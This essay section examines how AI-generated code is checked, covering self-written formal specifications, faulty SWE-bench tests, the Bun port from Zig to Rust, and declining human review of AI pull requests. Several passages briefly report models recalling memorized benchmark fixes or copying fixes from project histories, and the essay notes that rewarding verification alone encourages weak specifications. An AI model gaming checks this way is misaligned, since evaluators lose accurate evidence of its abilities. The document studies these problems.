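Expert reviewers also miss such faults. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,006 contest problems with expert-reviewed specifications, then tested the specifications on deliberately wrong outputs and found 60 incomplete postconditions. In a problem about finding the first and last positions of a number in a list, the postcondition accepted the positions −9 and −8.

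On this benchmark, the strongest model, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems, correct specifications for 57.2% and successful proofs for 13.8%. It produced all three for only 6.8%. At that rate, requiring a proof would reject nearly all of GPT-5.5's correct programs.

### Programs that pass without a useful guarantee

Verification can guarantee very little if nobody checks the specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 on the HumanEval problems to rerun an earlier method in which a model writes a program in Dafny for translation into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had confirmed only general properties, such as that the programs stop, and not that their answers were right. The programs listed some expected outputs, but Dafny assumes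 these are correct during verification and checks them only when the program runs.

Vempaty and colleagues emphasize a stricter measure, on which only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined requirement. They acknowledge that a postcondition can be meaningful without such a reference, so the share of programs with a useful guarantee about their output could be as high as 5.3%, which is still very low for programs that count as verified.

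They also built their own system, which requires every proof to refer to a separate specification. Claude Opus 4.7 again wrote both the specification and the code, in different roles. Of the programs that passed verification, 11.5% failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 14.8% failed them on problems from VeriContest. These programs had also passed the example tests in the problem descriptions.

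GPT-5.5's ordinary code failed on only about 2.5% of VeriContest problems. The two figures suggest that proving code meets a specification the model wrote itself can be weaker evidence than it sounds. They do not show that verification makes code worse, because they come from different models and methods.

### When one model writes both

If a model misreads a request, the same misreading can appear in both the code and the specification, and the proof will succeed. In the list example, a model that overlooks the word "first" could write a program that returns any matching position and a postcondition that accepts any matching position.

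Verifying generated code against a specification catches more misread requests when the two are written independently. Suppose a model misreads 10% of requests and makes the same mistake in the code and the specification. Verification then catches none of these errors. If a second author writes the specification and independently misreads 10% of requests, both misread the same request only 1% of the time, and even then they may misread it differently. Two models trained on similar text probably fall somewhere between these cases.

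The failures that Vempaty and colleagues measured could include shared misreadings, but they could also come from specifications that are too weak. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) found that models guided only by a prompt often write checks that are too weak to catch errors. A typical example is `len(intervals) >= 0`, which passes even when the program is wrong, because no list has a negative length.

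In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested models on 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python. The models had to rely on their own specifications, and an answer counted only if the specification covered all the listed requirements and the code met that specification. The specifications remained a major bottleneck. More detailed ones did not always make verification more successful, since they gave the model more to prove. Rewarding a system only for verified programs would therefore encourage weak specifications.

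The case for independent checking still holds, but the specification also has to be independent of the model that writes the code. Otherwise, the same model determines both what to build and what counts as correct, even if the verifier is sound. A short postcondition is often easier for a person to read than the code it describes, and testing the postcondition on deliberately wrong outputs can reveal gaps in it.

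### Faulty tests

Most generated code has no formal specification, so people judge whether it is correct by running tests. Two audits by OpenAI show that tests can be unreliable even after experts have reviewed them. The first audit examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code before the fix, and it succeeds if its changes pass the project's tests. Three experts independently reviewed each problem before the set was released in 2024.

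OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported on an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. Engineers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). That rate applies only to the hard problems in the audit, but the 82 faulty problems make up at least 16% of the full benchmark.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which is not in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

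OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from some of the problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that were almost impossible to solve from the description. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the web framework Django had added it around version 4.1. Such recall does not help with a new project, which has no published fix to reproduce.

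OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public problems are broken. Models had scored 80.3%, so if the estimate is right, the problems they passed include broken ones that make up at least a tenth of the full set. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the cases unsolvable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

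Overly strict tests make models' scores too low, while weak tests make them too high by accepting incomplete fixes. Human reviewers identified weak tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of all SWE-bench Pro problems, compared with 4.1% for OpenAI's automated review. Weak tests are the greater danger for a team that relies on tests to decide what to release.

### A port with a program to copy

Tests can do more when a working program already exists. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust. He used an early version of Claude Fable 5 to translate 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, and estimates that the work would have taken three engineers about a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so his account is not independent, but Willison (2026) confirmed from the program files of Claude Code,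 Anthropic's coding tool, that it now includes the Rust version.

The project had several safeguards that new software usually lacks. Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on both versions, and on Linux they made almost 1.4 million individual checks. For each change, one copy of Claude wrote the code and at least two others looked for errors without seeing the first copy's reasoning. The reviewers could also compare the new code with the original. Sumner merged the new version only after it passed the entire test suite on every platform.

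The port still introduced 19 known regressions, or about one for every 28,000 lines of the original. This is a minimum, because it counts only the errors found by July. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Zig always runs the expression inside `assert`, whereas Rust removes `debug_assert!` and its contents from release builds. One such expression added a file to a list, so the released program stopped adding it. The models in the altered-rules tests made a similar mistake when they gave familiar symbols their usual meanings.

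Another regression came from a temporary value of 64 that should have been 2,048. The mistake lowered the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Only a very large project would reach the new limit, so ordinary tests would not reveal the error. A related crash involved an off-by-one mistake that the port had copied from the Zig code, so comparing the two programs could not expose it.

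After the merge, the team began fuzzing Bun's parsers, which means running them on automatically generated inputs. About 100 billion runs led to around 15 proposed fixes. The team also completed 11 rounds of security review using Anthropic's software, though Sumner does not give the number of vulnerabilities found.

Rust's compiler provides a different kind of check by rejecting many common memory errors, such as using memory after the program has released it, without anyone having to write a specification. However, about 4% of the new code is in blocks marked `unsafe`, where the compiler cannot give the full guarantee. The port is good evidence that models can translate a large program under close supervision, but much weaker evidence about new software, which has no earlier version to define correct behavior.

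### Merges, reverts and review

Evidence from everyday software development covers a wider range of code, but its measures of quality are cruder. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026 and analyzed 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

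The company merged about the same share of pull requests as before, and a slightly smaller share reversed earlier changes. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He et al. interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

They acknowledge that these measures miss defects, production incidents and long-term maintenance problems. For example, developers won't reverse a change because of a vulnerability they haven't noticed. The total number of reversals can also grow while the rate stays stable. At April 2026 levels of AI use, their estimates imply 1.8 times as many pull requests per developer as without AI, and 1.4 times as many reversals.

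The merge rate is harder to interpret because the review process also changed, and a merge involved less human scrutiny at the end of the study than at the start. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with written comments from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

Studies of public projects also suggest that people examine many AI-assisted changes only briefly. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by people with AI received no comment or review from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that pull requests with signs of AI use were less likely to receive a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. That gap disappeared when the study weighted the results by contributor, so it may have more to do with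 who used AI than with how reviewers treated AI-written code. Comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of pull requests.

The merge rates also vary with the kind of work. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) found that, among changes meant to make programs faster, projects merged 57% of those from agents and 65% of those from people. The median time to merge was about two minutes for an agent's change and more than two and a half hours for a person's. Two minutes is rarely enough to check that faster code still gives the right results in unusual cases.

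### Matching the check to the code

The right way to check generated code depends mainly on whether anyone can state the correct behavior in advance. For a sorting function, a short postcondition is enough: the output must be in order and contain exactly the same items as the input. Both conditions are necessary, because a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the first. Proving that such code meets its postcondition is worth the effort when many other programs rely on it or a mistake would cause serious harm.

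Developers who port or optimize a program can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. They should include inputs at the limits, since random ones would almost never expose an error like the one in the gift-card program. If the old version has known faults, somebody has to decide which differences are improvements.

People often discover what they want from a new product feature only by using it. Tests can guard the behavior people have agreed on, but they can't supply the missing requirements. Releasing the feature to a few users first and keeping the old version available limits the harm from a mistake, but this is a poor approach for code that can leak private data or make an irreversible payment.

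| Kind of code | Suitable check | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Small components with exact requirements, such as sorting or access rules | A proof, with a specification that someone other than the code's author has reviewed and tested on wrong outputs | Missing requirements, and errors in the verifier, compiler or hardware |
| Ports and optimizations | Comparison with the old version on ordinary and boundary inputs | Inputs that nobody tried, and faults that both versions share |
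| Programs that read files or messages from strangers | A memory-safe language and fuzzing | Wrong results that do not cause a crash, and any code marked `unsafe` |
| Routine processing where occasional errors are tolerable | New random tests drawn from real inputs | Rare cases, and any change in the inputs after testing |
| New features with unsettled requirements | Human review, trial use and gradual release | Delayed harm, and situations that reviewers and early users did not meet |
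| Systems assembled from many separately tested parts | Tests of the whole system, including failures of individual parts | Most combinations of states, because there are too many to try |
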